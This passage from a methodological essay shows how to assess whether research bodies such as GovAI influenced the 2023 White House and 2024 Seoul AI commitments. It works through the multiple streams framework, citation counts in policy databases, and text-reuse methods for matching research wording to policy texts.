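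The politics stream covers who holds office, what organised interests want and what policy-makers believe the public mood is. A change in the problem or politics stream can open a policy window, a short period in which officials can adopt a proposal because attention, a ready solution and political will coincide. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone can use them. The people who do use them are called policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, money or reputation in a proposal and connect it to a problem while the window is open.

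### Agenda windows and decision windows

Kingdon mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda, whereas most influence claims concern what a policy contains. Nikolaos Zahariadis extended the framework to decisions in the 1990s, in a study of privatisation in Britain and France. In *Straightening the three streams* (2015), Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer proposed a separate coupling process for decisions. A policy entrepreneur gets a proposal onto the agenda, and a political entrepreneur, who holds an elected leadership position, builds a majority for it. A research body can be prominent at the agenda stage and have no part in the decision.

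The AI commitments needed the consent of every company that signed, but not a parliamentary majority. Kingdon thought that interest groups mostly block or adapt proposals already on the agenda. The companies affected by the AI commitments also had to adopt them, so each had something close to a veto over its own participation. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) cites a 1997 study by Lober, which found that voluntary agreements between governments and companies develop through a distinctive process. For these agreements, an assessor has to ask what the signatories would accept as well as what officials wanted.

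Zahariadis also argued that the stream in which a window opens affects which proposals succeed. In his account, quoted by Hudson, when a window opens in the politics stream, officials usually look for a problem that suits a solution they already favour, guided by the ruling party's ideology. When a window opens in the problem stream, they look for a solution to the problem. An outside research body probably has a better chance in the second case, because officials are still looking for a solution.

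### Where a research body fits

Crises and changes of government open policy windows, but research bodies rarely do. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave. A research body may still determine which proposal is available when a window opens. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that once attention has shifted to a problem, it is too late to develop a new solution. It is therefore usually more plausible that a research body supplied the content of a provision than that it put the subject on the agenda.

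There are exceptions, because somebody has to persuade policy-makers that a condition is a problem. Herweg and colleagues use Åsa Knaggård's term "problem broker" for whoever does this. In 2023 several non-profit organisations took on this role by publicising the dangers of advanced AI. If one of them also proposed safety measures, an evaluator needs separate evidence for its influence on the agenda and its influence on the text.

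### Building the timeline

The procedure starts with a timeline for each stream. The problem timeline should include the date of any crisis and evidence that policy-makers noticed it and thought they had to act, since they may have ignored it. Herweg and colleagues recommend looking for this evidence in speeches, interviews and memoirs. The politics timeline should record changes of office and the positions of everyone who could adopt or block the text. The policy timeline should record when someone outside its authors' circle first saw each proposal, which may be months before publication.

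The assessor should then decide when the window opened, ideally before checking the dates of the research being assessed. Otherwise the assessor may be tempted to choose an opening date that makes the research look well timed.

The next step is to list every proposal available at that point, including those that lost and those written for other problems. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* gives the example of American tax reform. Treasury experts first proposed closing loopholes to make income tax fairer, and others later promoted the same reform as a cure for complexity and economic inefficiency. Software companies were likewise rewarding outsiders for reporting security flaws long before the White House pledge included something similar for AI. A search limited to AI safety papers would miss that source.

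For each proposal, the assessor also needs to know who carried it to the people writing the policy. That person is often not the one who came up with it. One way to identify carriers is to count their speeches on the subject. Herweg and colleagues describe a study by Cook and Rinfret, which found that Lisa Jackson, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave far more speeches on climate change than her predecessors. Counting speeches works less well for researchers who advise in private. For them, Herweg and colleagues suggest interviews, assuming that people whom many interviewees mention are better connected.

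### The AI policy window of 2023 and 2024

The table applies the first part of this procedure to the two sets of commitments. Several events belong to more than one stream, and the table lists each under the stream where it probably mattered most.

| Date | Stream | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Policy | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| 26 January 2023 | Policy | NIST publishes its AI risk framework |
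| 14 March 2023 | Problem | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and reports that outside experts tested it |
| 22 March 2023 | Problem | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems |
| 4 May 2023 | Politics | Vice-President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies |
| May 2023 | Policy | GovAI researchers publish a survey of experts on what leading AI companies should do |
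| 16 May 2023 | Policy | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes licensing and independent audits to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May 2023 | Problem | Researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 7 June 2023 | Politics | The UK announces that it will host an AI safety summit |
| **21 July 2023** | **Decision** | **The White House announces the first commitments** |
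| 19 September 2023 | Policy | Anthropic publishes a policy that ties its safeguards to thresholds of AI capability |
| 27 October 2023 | Policy | The UK government publishes a paper on safety processes for AI companies |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Politics | The UK hosts the summit at Bletchley Park, and South Korea agrees to co-host the next one |
| 18 December 2023 | Policy | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
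| 17 May 2024 | Policy | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| **21 May 2024** | **Decision** | **Companies sign the Seoul commitments** |

The first window probably opened between the release of GPT-4 and the White House meeting on 4 May, which was a clear public sign that the administration wanted something from the companies. Counting from that meeting, officials had eleven weeks. An assessor who counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would get almost eight months, and more research would appear to have arrived in time. The May date seems a better measure of the administration's readiness to act. Eleven weeks is enough to choose and edit proposals but hardly enough to develop them from nothing, so most of the content probably existed by early May.

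The Seoul window was different because everyone knew about it in advance. In a study of Canadian federal politics, Michael Howlett found that routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, were far more common than random ones. A scheduled summit resembles a routine window. Research bodies had more than six months to prepare for Seoul, and any that hoped to affect the summit would have tried to publish shortly before it. A relevant paper published then is therefore weak evidence of influence.

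### From the timeline to rival explanations

The promise of outside testing in the White House pledge could have had sources other than GovAI's survey. The Blueprint had already called for testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, so officials could have drawn on their own document. OpenAI had used outside testers for GPT-4, so companies could have promised what at least one of them was already doing. On the day of the May meeting, shortly before the survey appeared, the White House also announced that several developers would let the public test their models at a hacker convention that summer, so officials had already secured one form of outside testing.

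All these explanations are compatible with some influence from GovAI, whose staff could have discussed testing with companies or officials well before May. But they rule out the claim that its survey introduced the idea. A narrower claim is still possible, perhaps that GovAI's work made the promise stronger or more specific, but it needs evidence about the drafting.

The timeline suggests that the companies or the UK government were the immediate source of the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published thresholds in 2023, and the UK's October paper recommended them to the industry. The American research group now called METR had also promoted such policies since September 2023. An assessor would have to investigate whether GovAI contributed indirectly by influencing any of these sources.

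Some rival explanations come from the politics stream and don't depend on anyone having proposed the policy. The White House wanted a result before Congress could legislate, and a voluntary pledge could contain only what all seven companies would sign. These constraints alone might have produced a list of moderately demanding practices that the companies already followed or planned to adopt. Researchers looking for documents with similar content can easily miss such an explanation.

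The list of proposals also helps estimate the Type I error. Suppose officials had ten proposals from other sources, and eight included outside testing. Officials who had never seen the research and picked one of the ten at random would still have promised outside testing with a probability of 0.80. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, which raises the probability of influence from 0.50 to 0.54. If only one of the ten had included outside testing, the ratio would be 9.5 and the probability would rise to 0.90.

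Officials don't choose at random, and a proposal from a company that has to sign should count for more than one from an institute whose work nobody in government reads. The calculation is still useful because it replaces an impression that an idea was already circulating with a count that others can check. A long softening-up process also makes it harder to credit the research with the policy. GovAI's survey found almost unanimous support among its respondents for outside audits, which is good evidence both that the idea was acceptable by May 2023 and that GovAI was far from its only supporter.

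### Why the framework fits almost everything

A timeline of three converging streams can look like an explanation while explaining very little. Mucciaroni argues that the framework as a whole cannot be falsified. An agenda consists of matters that decision-makers consider problems, so anything on it must have been considered a problem. The political climate includes the people in power, so any policy they adopt must have had a favourable climate. An assessor who knows that the White House pledge was made in July 2023 will therefore always find that the three streams came together then.

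The survival criteria can be circular in the same way. A pause in training and a licensing system were both available proposals in spring 2023, and neither entered the pledge. Saying that they were too costly or unacceptable explains nothing if the only evidence is that they failed. The assessor needs evidence from before the decision, such as company statements on what a pause would cost.

Mucciaroni also thinks that the framework explains better when an agenda changes than why. It concentrates on fast-changing factors and largely leaves out institutions, ideology and earlier events. Kingdon defended the neglect of history by arguing that every idea has earlier sources and the search for them would never end. An influence claim requires some of that search, but the search can reasonably stop at the first proposal that contains the specific undertaking.

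The streams' independence is also doubtful. Robinson and Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found that the same people took part in the problem and policy streams. AI policy in 2023 had a similar overlap. Altman proposed regulation to the Senate, signed the statement on extinction two weeks later, and led a company that joined the pledge in July. When a few people are active in every stream, the streams meet less by chance than Kingdon's metaphor suggests, and those people are strong candidates for having shaped the result.

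Most published applications do little to address these difficulties. *A River Runs Through It* (2016), by Jones and colleagues, reviewed 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited the framework and found that only 311 applied it. Cairney and Jones, drawing on an earlier version of the review, report that 34% of the 311 discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, the window and the entrepreneur) and 39 had clearly stated hypotheses. They also examined 41 studies, mostly from a list Zahariadis had compiled to show the approach at its best. Only three of these tested hypotheses, and fourteen relied on theory and documents without interviews. Cairney and Jones attribute this partly to a low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book and produce a publishable case study.

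In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022, of which 334 applied it.

Studies of AI policy share some of these weaknesses. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies the framework to the national AI strategies of the Gulf monarchies. It codes the challenges behind AI adoption, such as economic diversification, as the problem stream, proposed laws and guidelines as the policy stream, and references to leadership and resources as the politics stream. This is a reasonable way to describe the strategies, but official documents mostly record how a government presents its choices. They can't establish which stream was ready first or who brought a proposal to whom. The same method would reveal even less about the AI commitments, because their text is so short.

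### Hypotheses that can fail

Herweg and colleagues have tried to make the framework testable. Their version of its core hypothesis is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They specify what an assessor must observe for each condition. For example, the policy stream is ready if at least one available proposal meets the survival criteria, and the politics stream is ready if a key policy-maker actively supports the proposal and is willing to build a majority for it.

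These definitions are an improvement, but "more likely" describes a tendency across many cases, so a single success or failure can't confirm or refute it. Herweg and colleagues therefore want researchers to study windows in which nothing changed. Their best example is Zahariadis's study of British Rail, which the government privatised in 1993. He compared that success with four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, and found that the policy entrepreneurs' position and strategy mattered a great deal.

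The Bletchley and Seoul summits allow a small comparison of this kind. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities had already been proposed before Bletchley in November 2023, but the companies signed no joint pledge to set them until Seoul. Research that was equally available at both summits cannot explain the difference. OpenAI published its framework between the two summits and Google DeepMind published its own four days before Seoul, so the companies' growing readiness better explains the timing. GovAI could still claim some influence if its work helped shape those frameworks, but an evaluator would need to look for evidence of that inside the companies.

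## Counting citations in policy documents

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to collect. They are public and usually dated, and software can find thousands of them in an afternoon. A citation suggests that somebody who worked on the policy document knew of the research, though they may have known only its title. It doesn't show whether the document would have been different without the research.

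### How databases match research to policy

Many recent studies use Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019. Szomszor and Adie, who works for the company, explain how it collects its material in *Overton* (2022). Its software searches selected organisations' websites, downloads their documents, and extracts the title, the date and anything that looks like a reference. According to Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, the software then searches Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, for the reference's title, source and year to find the work's DOI, a permanent identifier. For references to other policy documents, it searches Overton's own index.

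Journal articles are therefore easier to match than the reports that research institutes publish on their own websites. Overton can match a report without a DOI only if the report is already in its index. Much research on AI governance takes this form.

Overton defines a policy document broadly, as one written mainly for or by policy-makers. This covers parliamentary transcripts and clinical guidelines, but also think tank publications. Murat and colleagues analysed the 17.5 million documents in the database in June 2025. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

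| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research | Share of all documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% | 52% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% | 22% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% | 24% |
| Others, mainly repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% | 3% |

Governments published only about half of the policy documents that cite research, and think tanks published almost a quarter. If an institute says 40 policy documents have cited its work, most of them may have come from other institutes.

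### What the databases miss or get wrong

The figure for governments may be low because officials don't use research, because they use it without citing it, or because the software misses their citations. Murat and colleagues can't say how much each contributes. They report that Overton is designed to avoid recording false references, even if it misses some real ones, and that it works best on Western reference styles. Two-thirds of the documents in Overton are in English.

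Citation counts also depend on the database. *How can policy document mentions to scholarly papers be interpreted?* (Yu, Murat and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of Overton with an older service, Altmetric, for 18,996 papers by Finnish social scientists. Overton found policy citations for about 39% of the papers and Altmetric for 9%. Overton held about 4.5 million documents in late 2021, roughly a quarter of its size in June 2025. A paper's count can therefore rise between two searches even if nobody has newly cited it, so any published count should give the date of the search.

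Some recorded citations aren't real. Yu and colleagues sampled 885 records from Altmetric and discarded 29% of them. In about 10% of the sample, the policy document had disappeared from the web. Almost as many records pointed to something other than a policy document, such as conference proceedings, and in another 7% the document didn't mention the paper at all. The sample took up to five records from each of Altmetric's sources, so small sources counted as much as large ones, and the error rate for the whole database may differ. Still, the rate in the sample is high enough that an assessor should open every document before counting the citation.

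Databases of published documents don't contain internal memos, briefing notes or unpublished drafts, where officials would be most likely to discuss an outside proposal before adopting it.

### Testimony before Congress

Some researchers count invitations to testify instead of citations. In *Predators and Principles*, Bland (2020) measured the influence of American think tanks by their appearances before congressional committees. Testimony has an advantage over a citation because it puts a named person in front of named legislators on a known date, so it can show that research reached decision-makers in time.

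But committees choose their witnesses, often because they already know what the witnesses will say. Bland found that think tanks with more social media activity, and more mentions in conservative media, appeared more often, so fame may explain part of the count. An appearance is good evidence of access, which an influence claim usually needs, but most witnesses have no visible effect on the law.

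### Carrying out a count

The assessor should first define the set of documents to search. For the White House pledge, this might be everything the US government published on AI before 21 July 2023. A later document may acknowledge that research influenced the pledge, but a citation in it can't be part of how the influence happened. The assessor should also report how many documents were in the set, since five citations in six relevant documents mean something different from five in six hundred. Overton's 17.5 million documents came as more than 19.6 million files, so the assessor should merge translations and separately published annexes with the main document to count each document only once.

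The assessor then sorts the citing bodies into at least governments, intergovernmental organisations and think tanks. Overton records where it found a document, and Murat and colleagues warn that the source isn't always the author. If a parliament publishes an institute's written evidence on its website, the institute's references to its own reports can look like citations by the parliament.

The next step, which takes the most time, is to read each citation in context. The OECD's AI policy observatory lists official uses of its work on a web page titled *OECD.AI cited by government and other institutions*. One entry, for a March 2026 speech by the chief economist of the European Central Bank, quotes a note on the sources of some data. The citation shows that the bank's staff found the OECD's figures useful, but it would be poor evidence that the OECD had changed the bank's thinking on AI.

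Finally, the count needs a comparison with organisations of similar size that work on the same subject. Simple averages are misleading here because citations are unevenly distributed. The average document in Overton contains 1.36 references to research, but more than nine in ten contain none, and one contains 14,633. Murat and colleagues therefore use a version of the geometric mean. They add one to each document's number of references, average the logarithms, convert the result back and subtract one. If nine documents contain no references and the tenth contains 1,000, the ordinary average is 100 and theirs is about 1. For an influence claim, it is often enough to count the documents that cite the institute, regardless of how often each one does.

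### Think tanks in American policy documents

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) is the largest study of think tanks that uses this kind of data. It covers about 2 million American policy documents in Overton, dated 1998 to September 2021, from 231 think tanks and more than 100 federal, state and city government bodies. Kim, Furnas and Wang examined whose policy documents the government bodies cited.

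The government bodies had cited 81,163 documents. Kim and colleagues called a document "science-based" if it cited at least one scientific publication, and 32,219 met that definition. Most of the other 48,944 came from other parts of government. Think tanks were the most frequent source of science-based documents, ahead of government bodies and intergovernmental organisations. Their share was highest in Congress, at close to 58%. Kim and colleagues conclude that think tanks are the dominant outside suppliers of science-based policy knowledge to American government.

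This is good evidence that officials read think tanks' reports, or at least cite them. It is weaker evidence that officials turn to think tanks when they want science, because think tanks cite research much more often than governments do. Suppose officials cited 100 government documents and 30 think tank reports without caring whether they were science-based. At the worldwide rates in the table above, about 5 of the government documents and 9 of the think tank reports would be science-based. Think tanks would then look like the main source of science, although officials had cited their reports less than a third as often as government documents.

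The comparison also leaves out academic papers that officials cite directly, so it doesn't show that think tanks matter more than universities. The overall result doesn't hold in every subject. Think tanks were the leading source in 13 of 17 policy areas, but in only 8 of 22 fields of research.

Kim and colleagues also examined whether congressional committees cite think tanks that share their politics. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher than under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. Senate committees also cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control, but their citations of right-leaning ones did not clearly change. The labels are debatable, since the study classes the American Enterprise Institute, which most people would call conservative,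 as non-ideological.

This pattern would appear if committees decided first and then looked for support. It would also appear if committee staff learned mainly from institutes they trusted, so it doesn't prove that the cited work had no influence. Either way, an institute's citations may rise after an election without any change in the quality or reach of its work.

### Centrality in the citation network

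In a separate analysis, Kim and colleagues assessed how prominent each think tank was among the others, using two measures of network centrality. Indegree counts the citations a think tank receives from other think tanks. Eigenvector centrality also gives more weight to citations from much-cited think tanks. Think tanks that cited science in a larger share of their documents were more central on both measures, even after the researchers controlled for age, revenue, location, ideology and number of documents.

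They describe this as a link between science and influence, but neither measure includes government citations. An institute with 500 citations from other think tanks and none from officials would have a higher indegree than one whose only ten citations came from the committee that drafted a law. Belonging to a large political camp also raises a think tank's score on both measures. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and the study contains 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones.

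The link with science may not be causal either. Citing research may make a report more credible, but a well-known institute may also attract staff who cite research. Kim and colleagues describe their results as associations. They limit their claim to influence within the observable network and list what it leaves out, including lobbying, private briefings and staff who move into government.

Their data end almost two years before the first set of AI commitments, so they can't settle a claim about either set. Their list of American think tanks includes the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but not GovAI, which is British.

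### The index of public profile

In an earlier attempt to measure think tanks, Clark and Roodman (2013) were more modest about what they had measured. *Measuring Think Tank Performance* ranked 18 American think tanks for the Center for Global Development, itself a Washington think tank. They collected five indicators: social media followers, web traffic, links from other websites, mentions in the news and citations in scholarly work. They rescaled each indicator to an average of 5, then took the mean of the five indicators.

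The Heritage Foundation scored highest, at 17.4, followed by the Brookings Institution at 11.9 and the Cato Institute at 8.0. Heritage led because of its more than 765,000 social media followers, and without that indicator Brookings would lead by 14.4 to 12.6. Dividing the indicators by annual spending changed the order much more. Heritage fell to fifth and the RAND Corporation fell from sixth to last, while the Center for Global Development rose from twelfth to fourth. Clark and Roodman acknowledged that their choices might favour their own employer.

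They called their index a measure of public profile because they didn't think readily available figures could capture the quality of research or its effect on policy. The index leaves out meetings with policy-makers, and they noted that some think tanks succeed "precisely by flying below the radar". In a passage quoted by On Think Tanks, they wrote that "think tank profile is not think tank impact". The Center for Global Development's *Measuring Think Tank Performance* (2015) updated the ranking with 2014 data and again presented it as a measure of public profile.

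Clark and Roodman also compared their figures with the best-known ranking of think tanks, which relies on expert opinion. The experts' ranking for use of the internet and social media had a correlation of only 0.43 with the measured online profile, and the correlation for use of the news media was 0.27. Both figures are imprecise because the comparison covered only 18 think tanks. But if experts are this unreliable about visibility, which can be counted, their rankings of influence deserve even less trust.

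### Citation studies of AI policy

*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used Overton to study AI policy documents and found that their number rose sharply from 2018. The scientific articles they cited came mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. An analysis of journal articles would largely miss an institute that publishes mainly on its own website, however influential it is.

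In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and over 1.6 million links between these documents and research articles. They distinguished direct citation from indirect citation, in which a policy document cites another document that cites the research, and examined whether the two reinforced each other. They found that indirect routes were important and that intergovernmental organisations often acted as intermediaries.

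This matters for GovAI, whose ideas might have reached a government through a report by the OECD or another such body. But indirect links accumulate quickly. Cao and colleagues' figures work out at more than 160 links per policy document, so a single link is very weak evidence of any one article's influence. Assessors who follow an indirect route should check at each step whether the specific idea was passed on, because the intermediary may have cited the research for something else.

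*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) examined 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations between 2015 and 2023. A small, closely connected group of scientists dominated these citations, and many of them served on high-level advisory bodies. Citations were more dispersed in AI governance than in established fields such as climate modelling. Advisory roles make citations harder to interpret, because a scientist on an advisory body may influence its report through discussion, and the report may cite her papers only because she took part.

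### Citation without influence

Symbolic use can produce a citation without any influence. Yu and colleagues coded the reasons for the citations in their sample and found that more than 30% were made to support the document's argument by listing relevant work. They also describe a study by Newson and colleagues of 86 documents on childhood obesity from New South Wales, Australia, which found that the citations weren't enough to prove that the research had influenced policy. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) also summarises Newson's study, and reports that most of the cited research was peer-reviewed and served to validate claims in the documents.

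An official who was persuaded by a paper would also cite it in support of their position, so a supporting citation doesn't prove that the research had no effect. As in Pelz's example, the order of events matters, so an assessor should look for the position in drafts or speeches from before the official could have seen the research.

The wording of a citation is also evidence of influence. Suppose a government paper lists an institute's report in a footnote with six others. The chance of such a footnote might be 0.40 if the report had shaped the paper and 0.25 if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises a probability of influence of 0.50 to 0.62. Now suppose the paper says that it took its definition of severe risk from the report. Such statements are rare even when a report has influenced a paper, so the chance of one might be only 0.10. But officials would almost never write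 this if it were untrue, and if the chance of that is 0.01, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.91. These numbers are invented, but under any plausible ones a single explicit credit is stronger evidence than several footnotes, a difference that a simple count of citations ignores.

### Influence without citation

A missing citation also doesn't show that research had no influence. The Seoul commitments list no sources, so the lack of a citation there is not evidence for or against influence.

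In documents that do have references, a missing citation is usually only slight evidence against influence. If officials cite 10% of the research they use and 1% of the research they don't, a missing citation lowers the probability of influence from 0.50 to about 0.48. It would be much stronger evidence in a long technical report that carefully credits its other sources.

Officials who get advice in private have no publication to cite, so an institute that works mainly through conversations will have few citations however influential it is. An institute that publishes constantly will collect them more easily.

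For the AI commitments, citation counting is therefore most useful when applied to earlier documents that were long enough to include references. The obvious candidates are NIST's risk framework of January 2023, the UK government's October 2023 paper on safety processes, and the safety frameworks that companies published before Seoul. If one of these credits a GovAI paper for an idea that later appears in the commitments, the research had reached people close to the negotiations in time to influence them. The assessor would still have to show that the commitments took the idea from that document.

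## Comparing the wording of research and policy texts

If officials copy a passage from a research paper into a policy without citing it, anyone can still compare the two texts. Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. Assessors can look for it by hand in two short texts, but they need an algorithm to compare thousands. Most of the algorithms that political scientists use were designed to detect plagiarism or compare genes.

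### Finding shared passages

*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) examines where the American health reform act of 2010 came from. The act's official history explains very little, because the Senate took a six-page bill about mortgage subsidies for military personnel, deleted the contents and inserted 906 pages of health policy. Most of the earlier work had gone into other bills, which failed.

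They defined a policy idea narrowly, as a passage that gives someone a legal power or duty. One example is the act's requirement that employers allow breaks for mothers to express breast milk. Their procedure had six steps:

1. They split every version of every bill from 2009 and 2010 into sections, since each section of an American law should contain a single proposal. This produced 119,704 different sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs.
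2. They indexed every ten-word sequence that occurred more than once, ignored those that occurred more than 100 times, and kept the pairs of sections that shared at least five sequences. The sequences can overlap, so an unbroken run of 14 words is enough. About 1.6 million pairs remained.
3. They extended each match outwards from the shared sequences with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic material, and gave it a score.
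4. Three people read 3,400 of the matches and judged whether each contained a shared policy idea. They agreed more than 90% of the time. These judgements led to a threshold score of 1,046.
5. The researchers discarded matches that scored less than this or lacked the words "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", one of which appears in nearly every passage that confers a power.
6. They trained a classifier to remove boilerplate, meaning standard passages such as reporting requirements, which turn up in many unrelated bills.

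### Scoring an alignment

The Smith-Waterman algorithm finds the stretch where two texts match best, even if the rest differs. This suits influence claims, because a research report and a policy seldom share more than a few passages. The *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) fellows built to trace American state laws, uses a simple scoring rule that adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap.

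Suppose a research paper recommends that "labs should commission independent external audits before release", and a pledge promises that "companies will commission independent audits before public release".

| Research paper | Pledge | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| commission | commission | +2 | 2 |
| independent | independent | +2 | 4 |
| external | (gap) | −1 | 3 |
| audits | audits | +2 | 5 |
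| before | before | +2 | 7 |
| (gap) | public | −1 | 6 |
| release | release | +2 | 8 |

The alignment leaves out the opening words because including them would lower the score. It continues past "public" because the match on "release" adds more to the score than the gap subtracts. If the pledge had instead read "companies will let outside experts test their systems in advance", the promise would be similar, but the two sentences would have no words in common and the score would be 0.

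Wilkerson and colleagues scored characters instead of words. They added 2 points for each match and subtracted 1 for each mismatch. They subtracted 5 for starting a gap but only 0.5 for each further character in it, so one long insertion lowered the score less than many short ones. Reaching their threshold of 1,046 takes at least 523 matching characters, or nearly 90 words.

### Where the health reform act came from

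Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law. About a quarter of the 204 had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act.

The earliest matches for the breastfeeding provision were two identical bills, one by Senator Jeff Merkley and one by Representative Carolyn Maloney. Neither was on the official list of related bills. The matching text covered little more than half of the relevant section in Merkley's bill and in the act, so a comparison of whole sections might have missed it. Maloney's website later said that she and Merkley had got the provision into the law. Her statement supports the causal claim in a way that the match alone cannot, though politicians like to take credit. Because the two bills were identical, the wording couldn't show which one the drafters had used.

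The search covered only two years of bills, and Maloney had been working on the subject for longer. The same limit affects the act's best-known provision, the requirement that individuals buy health insurance. Mitt Romney, who had signed a similar requirement into law as governor of Massachusetts, said he got the idea from the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation. A search of bills from 2009 and 2010 can't test this claim about a think tank's influence.

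### How accurate the matches are

Wilkerson and colleagues report that 65% of the matches their method found were genuine, meaning they contained a shared policy idea (precision), and that it found 97.3% of all genuine matches (recall). A list of 100 reported matches would therefore include 35 false ones and omit about two genuine ones. Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the classifier had failed to recognise. The researchers improved the classifier before producing the figure of 312 sections, so the final error rate was probably lower, but they don't report it.

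They call a missed match a Type I error and a false match a Type II error. This reverses the usual terminology, which process tracing also uses.

The two percentages may also have the wrong labels. *Detecting and Modeling Local Text Reuse* (Smith, Cordell and colleagues, 2014) describes the same experiment. Its results table gives 65% as the share of genuine matches that the method found (the recall) and 97.3% as the share of other pairs that it correctly rejected, although its text also calls 97.3% the recall.

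The arithmetic supports the table's labels. About 16% of the matches that people read were genuine. For a version of the method without the boilerplate filter, the two figures were 69.2% and 90.9%. If the labels are right, overall accuracy should be 0.16 × 69.2 + 0.84 × 90.9, or 87.4%, which is the accuracy reported. If the figures were precision and recall, overall accuracy would be about 92%.

If the table is correct, about 82 of every 100 matches the full method reports would be genuine, but the method would miss 35% of genuine matches. A reported match would then be more reliable than the published precision suggests, and the lack of a match would be much weaker evidence.

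Under either reading, these figures measure how well the method finds shared ideas. They can't be used as the Type I error rate for claims of influence, because two texts can share an idea without either having influenced the other.

### Reversed influence and common sources

Wilkerson and colleagues say that text reuse cannot establish causality, so a match cannot prove that one bill inspired another. They based their own claims of influence on the surrounding circumstances. If a research paper and a policy share a passage, the officials may have copied the paper, the researchers may have copied a draft of the policy, or both may have copied another source.

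The health act was less likely than most bills to have been copied by others, because its text was not public until the Senate inserted it. Most American bills are public for months or years before they pass, so other legislators and researchers can borrow from them. An institute that comments on a draft policy will repeat some of its terms, so its comments will resemble the final version. Wilkerson and colleagues suggest comparing the first version of a law with the last and tracing only the wording added in between. They did not do this in their wider analysis of the 2009–10 Congress, which found 2,474 shared ideas.

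Common sources are harder to rule out because the assessor may not know they exist. Small differences in wording can help. Smith and colleagues also studied nineteenth-century American newspapers, which reprinted one another's stories freely. In one story a man walks "backwards and forwards" in some papers and "backward" in others, and such changes are evidence of how a text spread. Similarly, if an institute altered a phrase from a government standard and the pledge contains the altered version, the institute is the more likely source, whereas a match with the original phrase is not evidence for or against the institute's influence.

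A match can also suggest where to look for other evidence. Smith and colleagues noticed that a Vermont newspaper and an Ohio newspaper had an unusual number of texts in common, and then found that the editors were brothers-in-law.

### Expert testimony and financial laws

Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, came closer to testing the influence of experts. He compared speeches at congressional hearings with the texts of four financial laws, using a plagiarism program that flags matching strings of at least five words, allowing for small differences. He then removed agency names, common phrases and other false matches by hand.

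| Law | Speeches | Speeches with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | 244 | 40 | 16% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | 838 | 70 | 8% |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program (2008) | 2,076 | 49 | 2% |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | 7,353 | 500 | 7% |

He also counts 158,113 "reused ideas" for the Dodd-Frank Act, an average of 316 for each speech with a match. That is far too many to be separate ideas. He compared the speeches with several drafts, so he probably counted the same phrase many times.

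For the Dodd-Frank Act, the odds that a speech contained a match were about two-thirds higher for academics than for other speakers. Speeches on complex subjects also matched more often, and Lerner concludes that Congress borrows experts' language when it lacks its own expertise. This is plausible, but technical subjects have fixed vocabularies, so an expert and a drafter who never met would still use some of the same phrases. His models also don't control for speech length, and longer speeches have more chances to match.

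Some speakers may have borrowed from the bill, rather than the reverse. Most of the Dodd-Frank hearings took place after the House bill appeared in December 2009, and a witness who quotes a bill to criticise it produces a match. Members of Congress gave more than a third of the speeches in Lerner's Dodd-Frank collection. Think tanks gave fewer than 4%, and he reports no separate result for them. He acknowledges that his method cannot find where an idea originated.

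The one match he prints in full is more convincing than the totals. A speaker named Bill Foster told a House hearing that credit ratings should use standard terminology, assume standard conditions of economic stress, correspond to definite probabilities of default and mean the same thing for every kind of asset. A draft of the Dodd-Frank Act called for a study of the same four proposals in the same order, and section 939 of the final Act also requires the study. The draft's wording of the proposals matches the speech for at most six consecutive words. Another part of the draft matches it for eleven, which is still too short for the filter Wilkerson and colleagues used. The best evidence of copying is the order of the list, which neither program takes into account.

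Even so, the match may not show the influence of an outside expert. Lerner describes Foster as a member of a task force on credit reporting, but a Bill Foster of Illinois also sat on the House Financial Services Committee. If they are the same person, the example shows a legislator getting his own proposal into a bill.

### Model bills

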